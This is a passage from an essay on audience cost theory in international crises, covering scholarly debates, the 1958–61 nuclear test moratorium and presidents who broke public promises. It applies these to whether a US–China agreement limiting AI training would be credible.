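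Snyder and Borghard argue that the publicity only held Nehru to a course he had already chosen. He was hawkish throughout, and he ordered the crucial troop movements when public interest in the border had died down. Indians opposed concessions because they thought China was the aggressor and expected to win, and they would have thought so regardless of what Nehru had said about his intentions. Slantchev reads the same events as strong support for audience cost theory. In his account, the opposition forced Nehru to publish the letters, the outcry left him unable to make concessions, and China attacked because it believed he was committed.

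Slantchev disagrees with Snyder and Borghard about Nehru's motives and about what counts as an audience cost. Slantchev includes the penalty a leader faces after persuading the public to want a firm policy, which Snyder and Borghard would attribute to the public's policy preference.

### Leaving a way out

Leaders can often back out of a threat because they word it to let them do so. Snyder and Borghard cite a 1977 study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, which found no case where a threat committed a leader who wasn't already committed. Leaders who issued a clear ultimatum had nearly always already decided to fight. The others were vague about what they would do, when they would do it, or what would provoke them.

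Leaders have a good reason to be this vague. In a crisis, a leader is still finding out how far his opponent will go. A clear threat makes him more credible, but it could also lead to a war he would have avoided by waiting.

President Dwight Eisenhower changed his wording as his needs changed during the crisis of 1954–55, when Communist China shelled islands that the rival government on Taiwan held near the Chinese coast. At first he hedged so that American doves would support him. To send a stronger signal, he later said he would use nuclear weapons as readily as bullets to defend the islands. After protests at home and abroad, he sent an admiral to suggest that Taiwan's leader withdraw his troops from the islands, but China eventually backed down anyway.

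In *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, a reply to Trachtenberg, Slantchev (2012) takes this evidence as a sign that audience costs exist. Trachtenberg also found that leaders avoid binding threats, and Slantchev asks why they would take such trouble to avoid a penalty that did not exist. He also sees a contradiction in Trachtenberg's argument. If public threats bind leaders, their opponents ought to notice, and if the threats are worthless, leaders have no need to avoid them.

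That is a good challenge, but vagueness alone doesn't show what a leader feared. A leader who fears the war itself, or worries that a clear threat will provoke his opponent or encourage a reckless ally, would hedge even if voters never punished anyone. A leader can also feel bound while his opponent fails to notice. Slantchev thinks opponents would have to be persistently dense to miss this, but Khrushchev, who consulted no experts on the United States before sending missiles to Cuba, seems to have failed to notice at least once.

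### Did the other side see a leader whose hands were tied?

Trachtenberg mainly tested whether the opponent believed that the leader could not easily back down because of voters. He concluded that opponents did not treat public threats as binding, and that other factors, such as military preparations and unexpected moves by third countries, explained the outcomes better.

The Fashoda crisis of 1898 shows how the test works. A French expedition had occupied Fashoda, on the upper Nile, which Britain considered vital to its position in Egypt. The British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published his uncompromising diplomatic correspondence with France, and some observers thought this had made it impossible for him to back down. France then withdrew. Described this way, the crisis fits audience cost theory.

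The order of events makes it less convincing. The British public was furious as soon as it learned what the French had done, and Salisbury was more flexible than either the public or the hardliners in his cabinet. In Trachtenberg's account, he published the letters to reassure angry voters that he was not giving too much away. After that he could not make even small concessions, but he had already been under pressure not to make them.

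Trachtenberg argued that France had known from the beginning how strongly Britain felt, so it learned little from the letters, and that it gave way because Britain prepared its forces for war. Slantchev agrees that the military preparations had this effect but rejects Trachtenberg's further claim that French policy was irrational. The French parliament had voted 477 to 18 to fund the expedition. Slantchev suggests that France was taking a reasonable gamble on Russian support and an international conference, and gave up when the support did not come. If he is right, France was less sure of Britain's position than Trachtenberg thought, and a signal could have made a difference, though that signal still seems to have come from the navy rather than the prime minister.

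The 1911 Morocco crisis is harder to reconcile with Trachtenberg's argument. The German foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, deliberately stirred up nationalist feeling with threats while demanding compensation from France, which was taking control of Morocco. Germany then backed down, and Trachtenberg himself wrote that its government paid "a huge political price" for doing so. Slantchev says the theory predicts exactly this. He also complains that Trachtenberg offers no evidence for claiming that Britain's public threats failed to influence the Germans.

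Even so, German nationalists wanted a better deal over Morocco, and they might have been almost as angry about a poor settlement if Kiderlen had never raised their hopes. The German government also backed down despite the anger at home, so it evidently preferred that anger to war.

Slantchev's sharpest criticism is that Trachtenberg applies different standards to similar evidence. In 1878, when Britain threatened war to make Russia give up some of its gains from a war with Turkey, the Russian ambassador in London advised his government not to be provoked by British war talk. Trachtenberg takes this as a sign that Russia was not worried about British audience costs, yet he gives little weight to Gromyko's warning to Khrushchev in 1962. Slantchev is right that one diplomat's advice doesn't show what the Russian government believed. But Gromyko gave his warning well before Kennedy made any threat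 about missiles, so he must have been predicting how Americans would react to the missiles rather than to Kennedy breaking a threat.

Trachtenberg later applied his approach to Vietnam in *Audience Costs and the Vietnam War* (McAllister, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2014). He recommends starting with cases in which historians have independently described something like an audience cost. Historians seldom know about the political scientists' theory, so they have no reason to favour it. He argues that Kennedy, despite his strong public language about defending South Vietnam, did not think he had to do whatever it took to prevent its defeat. A companion essay by Bronwyn Lewis reaches a similar conclusion about President Richard Nixon. She thinks he wanted only a decent interval between the American withdrawal and South Vietnam's collapse.

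Four other scholars commented on the essays, and all accepted that there were grounds for scepticism about audience costs in Vietnam. Richard Betts was only half convinced that the two presidents had been ready to accept defeat, which he distinguished from withdrawing without a victory. Fredrik Logevall thought that domestic politics had limited Kennedy's choices without dictating them, a description that would fit most of the leaders in this section.

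### A threat that Parliament did punish

Britain provides an older and clearer example of punishment. During Denmark's dispute with Prussia and Austria over the duchies of Schleswig and Holstein in 1863–4, the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, threatened to intervene on Denmark's side. Prussian and Austrian armies marched into the duchies in February 1864, but Palmerston did not respond with force and later withdrew his threat. In July a motion to censure his government narrowly failed in the House of Commons, and another passed in the House of Lords.

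This case is much closer than Suez to what Fearon had in mind, because a leader made a threat, dropped it and soon faced formal punishment. But Palmerston won re-election and remained prime minister until he died in October 1865. Opposition parties also commonly use censure motions, and many of those who voted for this one would have taken any chance to embarrass him.

The episode may have had more effect on his successor. Lord John Russell had been a hardline foreign secretary, but as prime minister he immediately adopted a much more restrained policy. If leaders react to punishment by threatening less often, one well-known case could discourage many later threats.

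### What case studies can miss

Kenneth Schultz argued in 2001 that a selection effect makes audience costs hard to find in history, because leaders avoid the threats that voters would punish them most for abandoning. In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018) credit him with calling these costs "dark matter", since researchers have to infer them from their effects.

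Snyder and Borghard think this defence goes too far. A leader can commit himself only by risking punishment, so at least a few leaders should miscalculate and be punished. If fear of voters holds a leader back, he may say so in private, and his opponent may discuss whether he is serious. Researchers can look for these conversations even when nobody was punished. Kennedy's recordings show how useful such evidence can be, but few leaders record their meetings.

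Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, are also ambivalent about the theory, but they doubt that this method, process tracing, works as well for audience costs as the critics believe. Officials may not write down what they all take for granted, and the surviving documents may come mostly from one side.

The Soviet withdrawal from Iran in 1946 illustrates the second difficulty. Trachtenberg, like some American officials at the time, attributed it to firm American threats. Slantchev uses Soviet archives to argue that Moscow wanted oil concessions and decided to leave because Iran had secretly agreed to them. Iran's parliament later rejected the deal, so it looked as if American threats had forced the Soviets out. If Slantchev is right, the crisis is not evidence for or against audience costs, and anyone who had read only the American documents would have been wrong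 about why it ended.

The choice of cases may also favour the theory less than it appears to. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco note that researchers often use a country's democracy score as a stand-in for its audience costs when choosing which crises to study. Snyder and Borghard considered only threats by democracies. If some authoritarian leaders also face heavy punishment for backing down, as the German case in 1911 suggests, Snyder and Borghard may have left out some of the best examples of audience costs.

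A more basic problem is that both studies mainly looked for audience costs large enough to dominate a crisis. *Limited Audience Costs in International Crises*, a paper in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, presents a model in which much smaller costs can reduce the risk of war by changing each side's bargaining leverage, even if they reveal nothing about its resolve. Historians would struggle to find such an influence in the records because it would be one consideration among many.

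### Loopholes in an AI limit

Snyder and Borghard studied only threats and took no position on whether promises work the same way. But a president who promised to limit AI training would have at least as much reason to want a way out as a leader who made a threat, and could easily adapt the excuses that leaders use in crises. The AI examples in the table are invented.

| Way out | In a crisis | After breaking an AI limit |
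|---|---|---|
| Say the commitment did not cover this case | The missiles are not offensive ones | The laboratory improved an old model and did not train a new one |
| Say a cheaper step fulfilled it | A boycott of the Olympics carried out the threat | The laboratory exceeded the limit but kept the model from the public |
| Say circumstances have changed | The weapons that prompted the threat never arrived | China is building a much larger model |

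In one respect, an AI limit might leave less room for such excuses. A leader who makes a threat chooses the words himself, but a limit that China also observed would probably be negotiated. Chinese negotiators could insist on a precise definition of a training run, and American negotiators would want the same precision from China. If the two governments published the text, voters could hold the president to it.

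But Snyder and Borghard found that audience costs mattered even slightly only when the public already wanted what the leader had threatened to do. By analogy, voters would probably punish a president for breaking an AI limit only if they already wanted the limit.

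## Are democracies believed more, and do autocrats pay a price too?

For an AI agreement between Washington and Beijing to work, each side would have to believe the other's promise. American voters might hold a president to his promise, but Xi doesn't depend on voters, so American officials would need some other reason to trust him. Many political scientists once thought this difference gave democracies a general advantage in making commitments. Later work has weakened the statistical case for that advantage and suggested that some autocrats also face an audience that could punish them.

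In Fearon's model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down, and he expected democracies to be that side. Voters can remove an elected leader at little risk to themselves, and the leader can't call off the punishment afterwards, while people who want to remove a dictator may have to risk prison or worse. If Fearon was right, other governments should find a democracy's intentions easier to judge, and two democracies should have less reason to fear each other.

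### The statistical case for democratic threats

The opposite prediction was also plausible. Democratic leaders can lose office over a costly war, so an opponent might assume they don't want to fight and call their bluff. Schultz (1999), in *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?*, saw that the threatened country's response could help decide between the two arguments. Countries should resist democracies more often than autocracies if reluctance to fight matters more, and less often if democracies bluff less.

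He used a database of disputes between 1816 and 1980 in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. He counted the target as resisting if it took any military action in return. After he allowed for military power, shared borders and what was at stake, democracies were almost 25 percent less likely than other states to meet resistance. On his estimates, becoming a democracy helped a state as much as becoming a major power. The effect was smaller, and no longer statistically significant, when he included disputes during the world wars.

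Even if the effect is real, voters' dislike of broken threats is only one possible cause. Schultz had proposed another, that opposition parties reveal whether a government means what it says. A leader with little support for war can't easily bluff if his opponents point this out in public, and his threat is more believable if they back it. Chinese officials could judge an American promise on AI the same way, by checking whether the other party had endorsed the limit. Its endorsement would also be some evidence of how the next president might treat the limit.

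Partell and Palmer (1999), in *Audience costs and interstate crises*, tested Fearon's model on dispute outcomes and reported that the results "strongly support" it. But they also found that the stronger country tended to do better, which his model doesn't predict.

Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser challenged this evidence in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012). They examined the databases that most researchers had used and found few threats of any kind in them, and few successful threats by democracies. Under the rules of the database that Schultz used, a navy that seizes a foreign fishing boat has started a dispute. If the boat's government sends no warship in reply, his test counts the episode as a successful threat, although nobody made one. Schultz had noticed part of the problem, but he got the same result when he excluded the roughly 27 percent of cases in which the initiator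 wasn't demanding any change.

Downes and Sechser also objected to how these studies measured success. A government can reject a demand without moving any troops, or move troops and later give in. They instead used a list of 210 threats made between 1918 and 2001, each demanding that another state do something or face military force. The list records whether each target complied. By this measure, threats by democracies were no more successful than threats by other states.

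Voters could still make democratic leaders' threats more credible, even if those threats succeed no more often than autocrats' do, because democratic leaders may make threats in harder cases. But the main statistical evidence for a democratic advantage came from data that mostly didn't measure it. Neither dataset covers promises to hold back, so Chinese officials would have little reason to trust an American AI promise merely because a democracy had made it.

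### Which autocrats have someone to fear?

Democracies could also lack an advantage because many autocrats face punishment too. Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, argues that most autocrats depend on a small group of powerful insiders, such as party officials or generals, who can punish them as voters punish leaders in democracies. These insiders make a leader's threats believable only if they can and will act together against him, they think worse of him for backing down, and foreign governments can see that he is at risk.

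Acting together is difficult because nobody wants to be the only rebel. Suppose two ministers each want to replace the leader but can succeed only if both move against him. If they can talk safely, they will find out that they agree. If the leader's secret police are listening, each has reason to praise him in public and keep quiet in private, so he survives. Weeks therefore looks at whether the leader personally controls the security services.

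She also looks at who controls appointments. Ministers who owe their jobs to the leader may fall with him, so they may prefer a bad leader to a new one. When Soviet officials removed Khrushchev in 1964, they first secured the support of the secret police, which he didn't personally control, and nearly all of the officials kept their posts afterwards. In North Korea, by contrast, Kim Il Sung once purged 17 of the 26 members of his Politburo and gave many high offices to relatives.

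According to Weeks, foreign governments only need to see that insiders could punish the leader, which is easier in a stable regime with a record of punishing leaders. They don't need to know what the insiders think about a particular crisis. A free press isn't essential, because insiders will know about a threat and a retreat whether or not newspapers report them.

Weeks tested this with disputes from 1946 to 1999, using Schultz's measure of resistance. The table gives her estimates of how often a target would respond militarily in a typical dispute over policy.

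| Government that starts the dispute | Can insiders or voters punish the leader? | Can outsiders see this? | Chance of a military response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable democracy | Yes | Yes | about 27% |
| Single-party regime | Yes | Yes | about 27% |
| Monarchy in which the royal family shares power | Yes | Yes | about 27% |
| Military regime | Yes | Yes | about 37% |
| New democracy | Sometimes | No | 44% |
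| Personalist regime, where one man controls the security services and appointments | No | They can see that he is safe | 48% |

In the table, only personalist regimes differ clearly from stable democracies. Schultz's theory about opposition parties can't explain the result for single-party regimes, which usually ban such parties. But Weeks relied on the same kind of data that Downes and Sechser later criticised, so their objection also applies to her comparison, and her percentages are less persuasive than her account of how insiders remove leaders.

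China is also hard to classify today. Weeks's data end in 1999, when the Communist Party's leaders had more power to check one another. China abolished its presidential term limit in 2018. Xi began a third term as party leader in 2022 and has removed a series of senior generals. By Weeks's tests of who controls appointments and security, Xi looks closer to a personalist ruler than his recent predecessors did.

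Her second condition is also harder to satisfy for an AI limit. Weeks assumes that insiders dislike a leader for backing down because it damages the country's credibility or shows that he is incompetent. Chinese officials might not see either problem in a leader who secretly broke an agreement with the United States and gained by it. They would probably be more likely than American voters to know about a secret training run in their own country, but they might not object to it. Weeks writes that researchers understand little about what such insiders want.

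### Protest as a signal from Beijing

A Chinese leader can also use public protest to show that he would find it hard to back down. *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (Weiss, 2013) starts from the danger that street protest poses to an authoritarian government. A crowd that gathers to denounce a foreign country may turn on its own rulers, and stopping it is politically damaging. Letting the protest go ahead therefore makes it harder for the government to back down, and foreign diplomats can see this.

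Weiss's two main cases are crises between China and the United States. In 1999, after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the Chinese government allowed large protests outside American diplomatic buildings. In 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, the government kept students off the streets. Weiss argues that these decisions affected how American officials judged China's resolve.

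Preventing a protest can also be a signal. ChinaFile's *Powerful Patriots*, a summary of Weiss's book on Chinese protest from 1978 to 2012, describes prevention as a credible sign of reassurance, because the government uses up political capital at home for the sake of cooperation abroad. This half of her argument is more relevant to AI. If Chinese nationalists were demanding that their country's laboratories ignore an agreed limit, Xi could silence them to show that he valued the agreement.

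However, in Fearon's terms, Xi would be sinking a cost rather than tying his hands. He would have given something up to keep the agreement alive, but he would face no extra penalty if he broke it a year later. To tie his hands, he would need a public that was angry about unsafe AI and hard to quiet. The Chinese government seems very unlikely to encourage large protests in favour of an agreement with Washington.

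Chinese citizens seem to mind some broken commitments. Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian audiences, rhetoric, and propaganda in international crises*, ran two survey experiments in China and found that people disapproved more of inaction when their government had explicitly threatened force. But they approved of vague threats, even empty ones. They also thought better of restraint when the government presented it as a route to future success or reminded them of past injustices by foreign powers.

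A government with that much influence over how events are presented could probably persuade its public to accept an AI limit. It could then justify a breach almost as easily, perhaps by accusing the Americans of cheating. American voters would at least hear some politicians and journalists dispute a president's account.

### Estimating the cost country by country

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco tried to estimate audience costs without assuming which kinds of government have them. They modelled relations between two countries as a game that goes on indefinitely. Every month, each country chooses a peaceful action, a hostile one such as a threat, or an attack. A country incurs its audience cost if it de-escalates while its opponent keeps up the pressure.

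The researchers then compared the game with what 179 pairs of countries did in each month from 1993 to 2007. How often a country starts disputes, and how often it backs down once in one, gives some indication of its audience cost. A single retreat is little evidence, since the government may have expected a lasting peace in return. The researchers chose the audience costs that made the whole record most likely under a model in which each government plans ahead and anticipates its opponent's choices.

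Democracies had larger audience costs on average, but the costs varied considerably within each type of government. A statistical procedure sorted the countries into groups, and the table shows the average for each group. A more negative number means a larger audience cost, measured in the model's own units rather than points of approval.

| Group | Average audience cost |
|---|---|
| Not strongly autocratic, no rivals, directly elected leader | −17 |
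| Not strongly autocratic, no rivals, no directly elected leader, free press | −17 |
| The same, but without a free press | −11 |
| Not strongly autocratic, with at least one rival (includes the United States) | −14 |
| Strongly autocratic, with legal rules for removing the leader (includes China) | −12 |
| Strongly autocratic, without such rules | −8 |

The gap between −17 and −11 fits Slantchev's argument that free media matter, although those two groups contain only about a tenth of the countries. A free press could matter even more for an AI limit than for a military threat, because training runs, unlike crises, don't take place in public.

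Democracies with more rivals tended to have smaller audience costs, and those of South Korea, Israel and India were only moderate by democratic standards. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco suggest that voters give their leaders more freedom when their country faces a persistent enemy. If so, American voters might be most forgiving of a broken promise to China, the country whose trust the president most needs.

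The −14 and −12 figures are averages for mixed groups, and the American group also includes Russia and Iran, so they don't directly compare Washington and Beijing. The data also end in 2007, before Xi came to power. A legal rule for removing a leader may do little to restrain that leader if nobody dares to use it. The model also counts any penalty for backing down first, whether or not the leader had made a promise, so part of the penalty may come from voters or officials who just wanted to stand firm.

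In the model, a larger audience cost made a country's opponent more likely to back down in about three-quarters of cases. It also made the country more likely to start disputes, because its leaders could count on being believed. When both countries' audience costs rose together, peace became more likely in 80 percent of pairs. Similarly, an AI limit would be safer if both leaders faced a penalty for breaking it.

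### Reading each other's promises

A penalty at home helps only if the other government believes the leader would face it, and people don't seem to assume that elections make a leader stand firm. In *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (2021), Joshua Kertzer, Jonathan Renshon and Keren Yarhi-Milo asked Americans which countries in imaginary disputes were more likely to stand firm. Respondents expected democracies to back down more often than dictatorships, the opposite of what Fearon's hypothesis implies.

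Chinese officials may share that impression, and Snyder and Borghard found that authoritarian leaders had often misread the domestic pressure on democratic leaders. But a reputation for backing down from a fight is little guide to whether a country will keep a promise of restraint. An official who thinks Americans are unwilling to go to war could still expect them to race to build a better model. He would learn more from American polls on the limit itself, and from whether Congress and the press were watching the AI laboratories.

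American officials would have less evidence. They can't poll Xi's colleagues, and they might not hear about a Politburo dispute until long after it ended. They would be unwise to assume that Xi faces no penalty, since party officials have removed powerful leaders before. But American officials couldn't estimate the size of the penalty or know whether breaking an AI limit would trigger it.

The difference matters even if the president's own promise is credible. In the earlier example, a penalty of 5 was enough to make the president keep the limit. If Xi faced the same choice with a penalty of only 2, he would get 12 by cheating and 10 by complying. American officials who suspected this would advise the president not to make the promise unless they could detect a Chinese breach in time to respond.

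## What happened to leaders who broke promises of restraint?

From early November 1958 until the end of August 1961, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union tested a nuclear weapon. Each government had said publicly that it would hold off for the time being, but they had signed no treaty, and each watched what the other did. This moratorium is the closest parallel to a promise of AI restraint, because two rivals stopped testing a weapon they were both racing to improve. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. Pollsters asked Americans about resuming tests both before and after testing resumed.

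The other American cases are promises to stay out of a war and a promise not to raise taxes.

### Eisenhower's offer to stop testing

In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Opposition to testing grew around the world. President Eisenhower was interested in halting the tests, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. But senior Pentagon officials and the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, thought the United States needed them to stay ahead of the Soviet Union.

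On August 22, 1958, Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests for one year from the start of talks on a permanent ban, "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union". He added in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* that a suspension was not disarmament in itself and would matter only if it led to further agreements.

The talks opened on October 31, but the Soviet Union kept testing for a few more days. Eisenhower complained about this on November 7 in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958). The Soviet tests had released him from his promise within a week, but he continued the suspension anyway, and the Soviet Union stopped testing.

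Time's *The Atom Nuclear Test Debate* described public discussion in the first year of the test suspension as "almost nil", until New York's governor, Nelson Rockefeller, argued that the United States should resume testing to avoid falling behind. Eisenhower had by then extended the suspension to the end of 1959. The Soviet government replied that it would not test until another country did, so, as Time pointed out, the United States would suffer a propaganda loss if it went first.

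On December 29, 1959, Eisenhower (1959) declared in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that the United States was "free to resume" nuclear testing but would announce any resumption in advance. It would also continue weapons research and laboratory experiments. Formally, only the promise of advance notice remained. Yet when the Soviet Union announced new tests 20 months later, the White House declared the country freed from its "promise" not to test, according to *U.S. Undecided on Resuming Nuclear Tests*, Realtime1960s' digest of that day's news. An AI limit could similarly expire while people still treated it as a commitment.

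### What Americans wanted before the Soviet tests

In April 1958, Gallup found that 60 percent of Americans opposed stopping nuclear tests and 28 percent supported it. A year earlier, 64 percent had said the United States should stop testing if all other nations did. Both figures come from *American Public Supports Nuclear Weapons Test Ban*, a collection of old polls by a campaign group, the Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers.

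*The Politics of Failure* (Graham 1989), a doctoral thesis that drew on more than 500 surveys, shows that these answers were consistent. In 1955 and 1956, interviewers asked people whether the United States should continue its hydrogen bomb tests, then asked those who said yes whether they would like an agreement under which every country stopped. Graham combined the answers and found that about 15 percent wanted the United States to stop regardless, 50 percent wanted it to stop only if every other country, including the Soviet Union, agreed to stop too, and 27 percent wanted it to continue in any case.

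Opinion turned against nuclear testing during the moratorium, at least in Minnesota. In a March 1960 poll there, 51 percent thought resuming tests that year was a poor idea and 28 percent thought it was a good one. Asked about the disadvantages of resuming, people mentioned fallout three times as often as they mentioned other countries losing faith in the United States. Eisenhower did not resume testing before he left office in January 1961. If he had, he might have lost political support, but probably more because of fallout than because he had broken his 1958 promise.

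By early 1961, before the Soviet Union broke the moratorium, most people favoured resuming nuclear tests, both in Minnesota and nationally. In June, Gallup's interviewers reminded people that each country had "voluntarily agreed" not to test, and a majority still wanted the United States to start again. This is the episode's most important finding for AI, because it suggests that a president who broke the moratorium first would apparently have had most voters' support.

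The wording of the questions makes this less certain. Gallup's interviewers also told people that no permanent agreement had been reached, and the Minnesota pollsters asked people to answer "in view of that". The earlier Minnesota question gave no such reason. Relations with Moscow had also worsened after the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane in May 1960 and a summit in Paris collapsed. And it is easier to tell an interviewer that the country should resume testing than to approve of a president who has just resumed it amid worldwide protest.

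### Kennedy follows the Soviet Union

The Soviet government announced on August 30, 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and set off about 45 explosions over roughly the next 65 days. It had an excuse, since France, an American ally that was not part of the moratorium, had been testing since 1960. But the Soviet Union had plainly been preparing in secret. According to Time's *The Atom Decision to Test*, the tests greatly increased the explosive power Soviet warheads could deliver for their weight.

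Kennedy ordered American tests on September 5. In *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests* (Kennedy, 1961), he blamed continued Soviet testing, said the country had "no other choice", and promised that the tests would produce no fallout. Two days earlier, he and the British prime minister had offered to ban tests in the atmosphere, and he left that offer open until September 9. The American tests began on September 15.

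Later that month, 89 percent of Minnesotans approved of the decision. In a national survey two years later, 82 percent approved and 10 percent did not. *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* (Harris, 1963) also reported people's reasons, as percentages of the whole public.

| Reason for approving | Percent | Reason for opposing | Percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay ahead of Russia | 45 | Tests endanger health | 4 |
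| No other choice | 13 | Have enough bombs now | 3 |
| Be ready for anything | 12 | Two wrongs don't make a right | 3 |
| Develop weapons | 6 | | |
| Stand up to Russia | 5 | | |
| Test peaceful uses | 1 | | |

Hardly anyone objected on principle, and those who did conceded that the Soviet Union had done wrong first. More than half of those who approved did so to stay ahead of Russia. That reason would have applied equally if the Soviet Union had kept to the moratorium, which is consistent with the polls from early 1961.

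Atmospheric tests were harder to sell because they did produce fallout. Kennedy announced on March 2, 1962 that they would begin in late April unless the Soviet Union agreed to a treaty first. He argued that Soviet progress threatened American nuclear superiority. According to Time's *The Atom*, he had already neutralised what little opposition there was at home. He had also delayed the announcement until the test site was nearly ready, to give people around the world less time to protest.

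Public opinion moved towards him. When Gallup first asked in November 1961, more Americans opposed atmospheric tests than favoured them, but Graham found that at least 60 percent were in favour by the following spring. Iowans favoured the tests by 55 percent to 32 in November and by 61 to 23 in April. When pollsters asked the Iowans who were opposed in November why, the most common answer was the danger from fallout, followed by the view that the tests were unnecessary. About one in seven hoped that other countries might stop if the United States held back. Graham's list of reasons does not include the country having given its word.

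Kennedy's popularity does not seem to have suffered. Time's *Nation High Wire Act* reports that his approval rating rose from 71 percent in July 1961 to 79 percent in March 1962, then fell to 69. The magazine attributed the rise to the crisis over Berlin and the fall to his quarrel with the steel companies. In November 1962, a few days after the Cuban missile crisis, his party lost only a handful of seats in the House and gained some in the Senate.

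There could have been an audience cost too small to notice among these larger events. But Kennedy was also unusually well protected against one, because the promise had been Eisenhower's, it had formally expired, and the Soviet Union had broken the moratorium first. Leading politicians of both parties also agreed with him, so voters heard few prominent people accuse him of breaking his word. The day after his March speech, former president Harry Truman, a Democrat, said the country "should never have stopped" testing, and Herbert Hoover, a Republican, also supported him, according to Realtime1960s' *Truman Says Kennedy on the Right Track With Nuclear Test Policy*.

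Foreign governments were understanding too. *Memorandum from Battle to Bundy, April 27*, an official assessment from 1962, noted that allies supported the tests and that India, Indonesia and other non-aligned countries had reacted with more restraint than expected. It attributed this partly to Moscow having broken the moratorium first. Kennedy's decision to wait a few days in September may have helped by giving foreign critics time to condemn the Soviet Union alone. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water in August 1963, less than two years after the moratorium collapsed.

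### Lincoln in 1861 and Wilson in 1917

Abraham Lincoln took office in March 1861, after seven Southern states had declared that they were leaving the Union. In his inaugural address he said he would hold federal property and collect duties in the South, but that beyond what this required "there will be no invasion". Southern forces bombarded Fort Sumter, a federal fort, on April 12. Lincoln imposed a naval blockade and called up troops, but in a letter quoted by Levy and colleagues, he still told a Maryland politician that he did not intend to invade Virginia, "as I understand the word invasion". He approved an attack in Virginia at the end of June, and his army lost the battle of Bull Run on July 21.

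Lincoln justified the invasion by saying that the South had started the war. The wording of his promise also allowed him to argue that recovering federal property required an army. Opinion polls did not exist, so elections are the only measure of how the country reacted. His party lost seats in the House in 1862, after a year and a half of heavy casualties and a few weeks after he announced that he would free slaves in rebel territory. He won re-election in 1864, when the Union was clearly winning. Voters in the rebel states, who had the most reason to resent an invasion, took no part.

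Woodrow Wilson's 1916 campaign used the slogan "He kept us out of war". This described his record and was not quite a promise, though many voters must have taken it as one. He won narrowly. In February 1917 Germany began sinking neutral ships without warning, and newspapers soon published Germany's secret offer to Mexico of an alliance against the United States. Wilson asked Congress to declare war, arguing that Germany had left him no alternative. Both chambers voted for war in April by large majorities.

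Wilson's party lost control of both chambers of Congress in November 1918, days before the war ended in victory. The loss is weak evidence of a delayed punishment, because the president's party usually loses seats at midterm elections, and voters also had complaints about high prices and his plans for the peace. Even if many of them were angry about the war, they might have been just as angry at a president who had entered it without ever letting his supporters campaign on peace.

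### Roosevelt in 1940 and Johnson in 1964

Franklin Roosevelt's promise was much more explicit. A few days before the 1940 election he told parents in Boston, "Your boys are not going to be sent into any foreign wars." He left out the exception in his party's platform for an attack on the United States. In 1941 he supplied Britain with weapons and ordered the navy to fire on German submarines that threatened shipping, so his critics could say he was edging into the war long before he had to. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December, and Germany declared war on the United States four days later.

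After that, Roosevelt hardly needed to justify himself. His approval rating reached 84 percent in January 1942, the highest of his presidency, according to Time. The Democrats lost many House seats that November, when the war was going slowly and the government was rationing goods, but he won a fourth term in 1944. His case is very weak evidence of how voters treat a broken promise, because almost nobody thought he should have kept this one.

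Lyndon Johnson had less of an excuse for breaking his promise. In October 1964, while his opponent was calling for a tougher policy in Vietnam, he told an audience in Ohio that "we are not about to send American boys" to do what Asians should be doing for themselves. He won by a landslide. In March 1965 he sent marines to Vietnam, and by the end of the year nearly 200,000 American troops were there. He pointed to attacks on American bases and to the danger that South Vietnam would fall. The attacks were real, but they did not compel him to go to war as Pearl Harbor had compelled Roosevelt.

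According to Gallup's *Timeline Polling History Events Shaped United States World*, 25 percent of Americans called sending troops to Vietnam a mistake in 1965, and 61 percent did in 1971. Johnson had already contradicted his 1964 campaign by 1965, when people would have remembered it better, so his inconsistency cannot explain the increase by itself. Casualties and the failure to win are more likely causes.

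The promise may still have hurt Johnson later. By 1966 journalists were writing about a "credibility gap" between what his administration said about the war and what it did. Voters who had overlooked the reversal while the war seemed necessary could hold it against him once the war was going badly. He announced in March 1968 that he would not run again. If voters treat AI the same way, a president who broke a promise of restraint might face little criticism for it until a model caused serious harm or the expected lead failed to appear.

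### Bush and "no new taxes"

The presidents in these conflicts could at least partly blame an enemy, but George H. W. Bush had no enemy to blame when he broke his promise on taxes. He told the Republican convention in August 1988, "Read my lips: no new taxes", and the line became the best-known of his campaign. In June 1990 he accepted that a deal to cut the budget deficit would have to include more tax revenue, and in November he signed a law that raised the top income tax rate. He argued that the deficit had become too dangerous to ignore and that the Democrats, who controlled Congress, would not agree to a deal without tax increases.

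Many Republicans in Congress rebelled, and Bush's approval fell sharply during the budget fight that autumn. It then rose to nearly 90 percent in early 1991, after victory in the Gulf War. So within months, a success in another area could hide whatever penalty he had incurred. The pledge became an issue again in 1992, when Patrick Buchanan used it in advertisements against him in the Republican primaries and Bill Clinton's campaign did the same in the autumn. Bush said during the campaign that agreeing to the tax increase had been a mistake, and lost with 37 percent of the vote.

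This is the best example here of voters punishing a broken promise, but a recession had also hurt Bush, and a third candidate, Ross Perot, took almost a fifth of the vote. The people angriest about the broken pledge were also those who most disliked taxes. They would have objected to the increase even if Bush had promised nothing, though perhaps less loudly, and Buchanan's advertisement would have been weaker.

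Breaking the pledge probably hurt Bush politically because his own supporters wanted him to keep it, and because it was short and had no conditions, so nobody needed an expert to tell them he had broken it.

### What the cases have in common

| President | Did a rival move first? | Was the new policy popular at first? | Did it succeed? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
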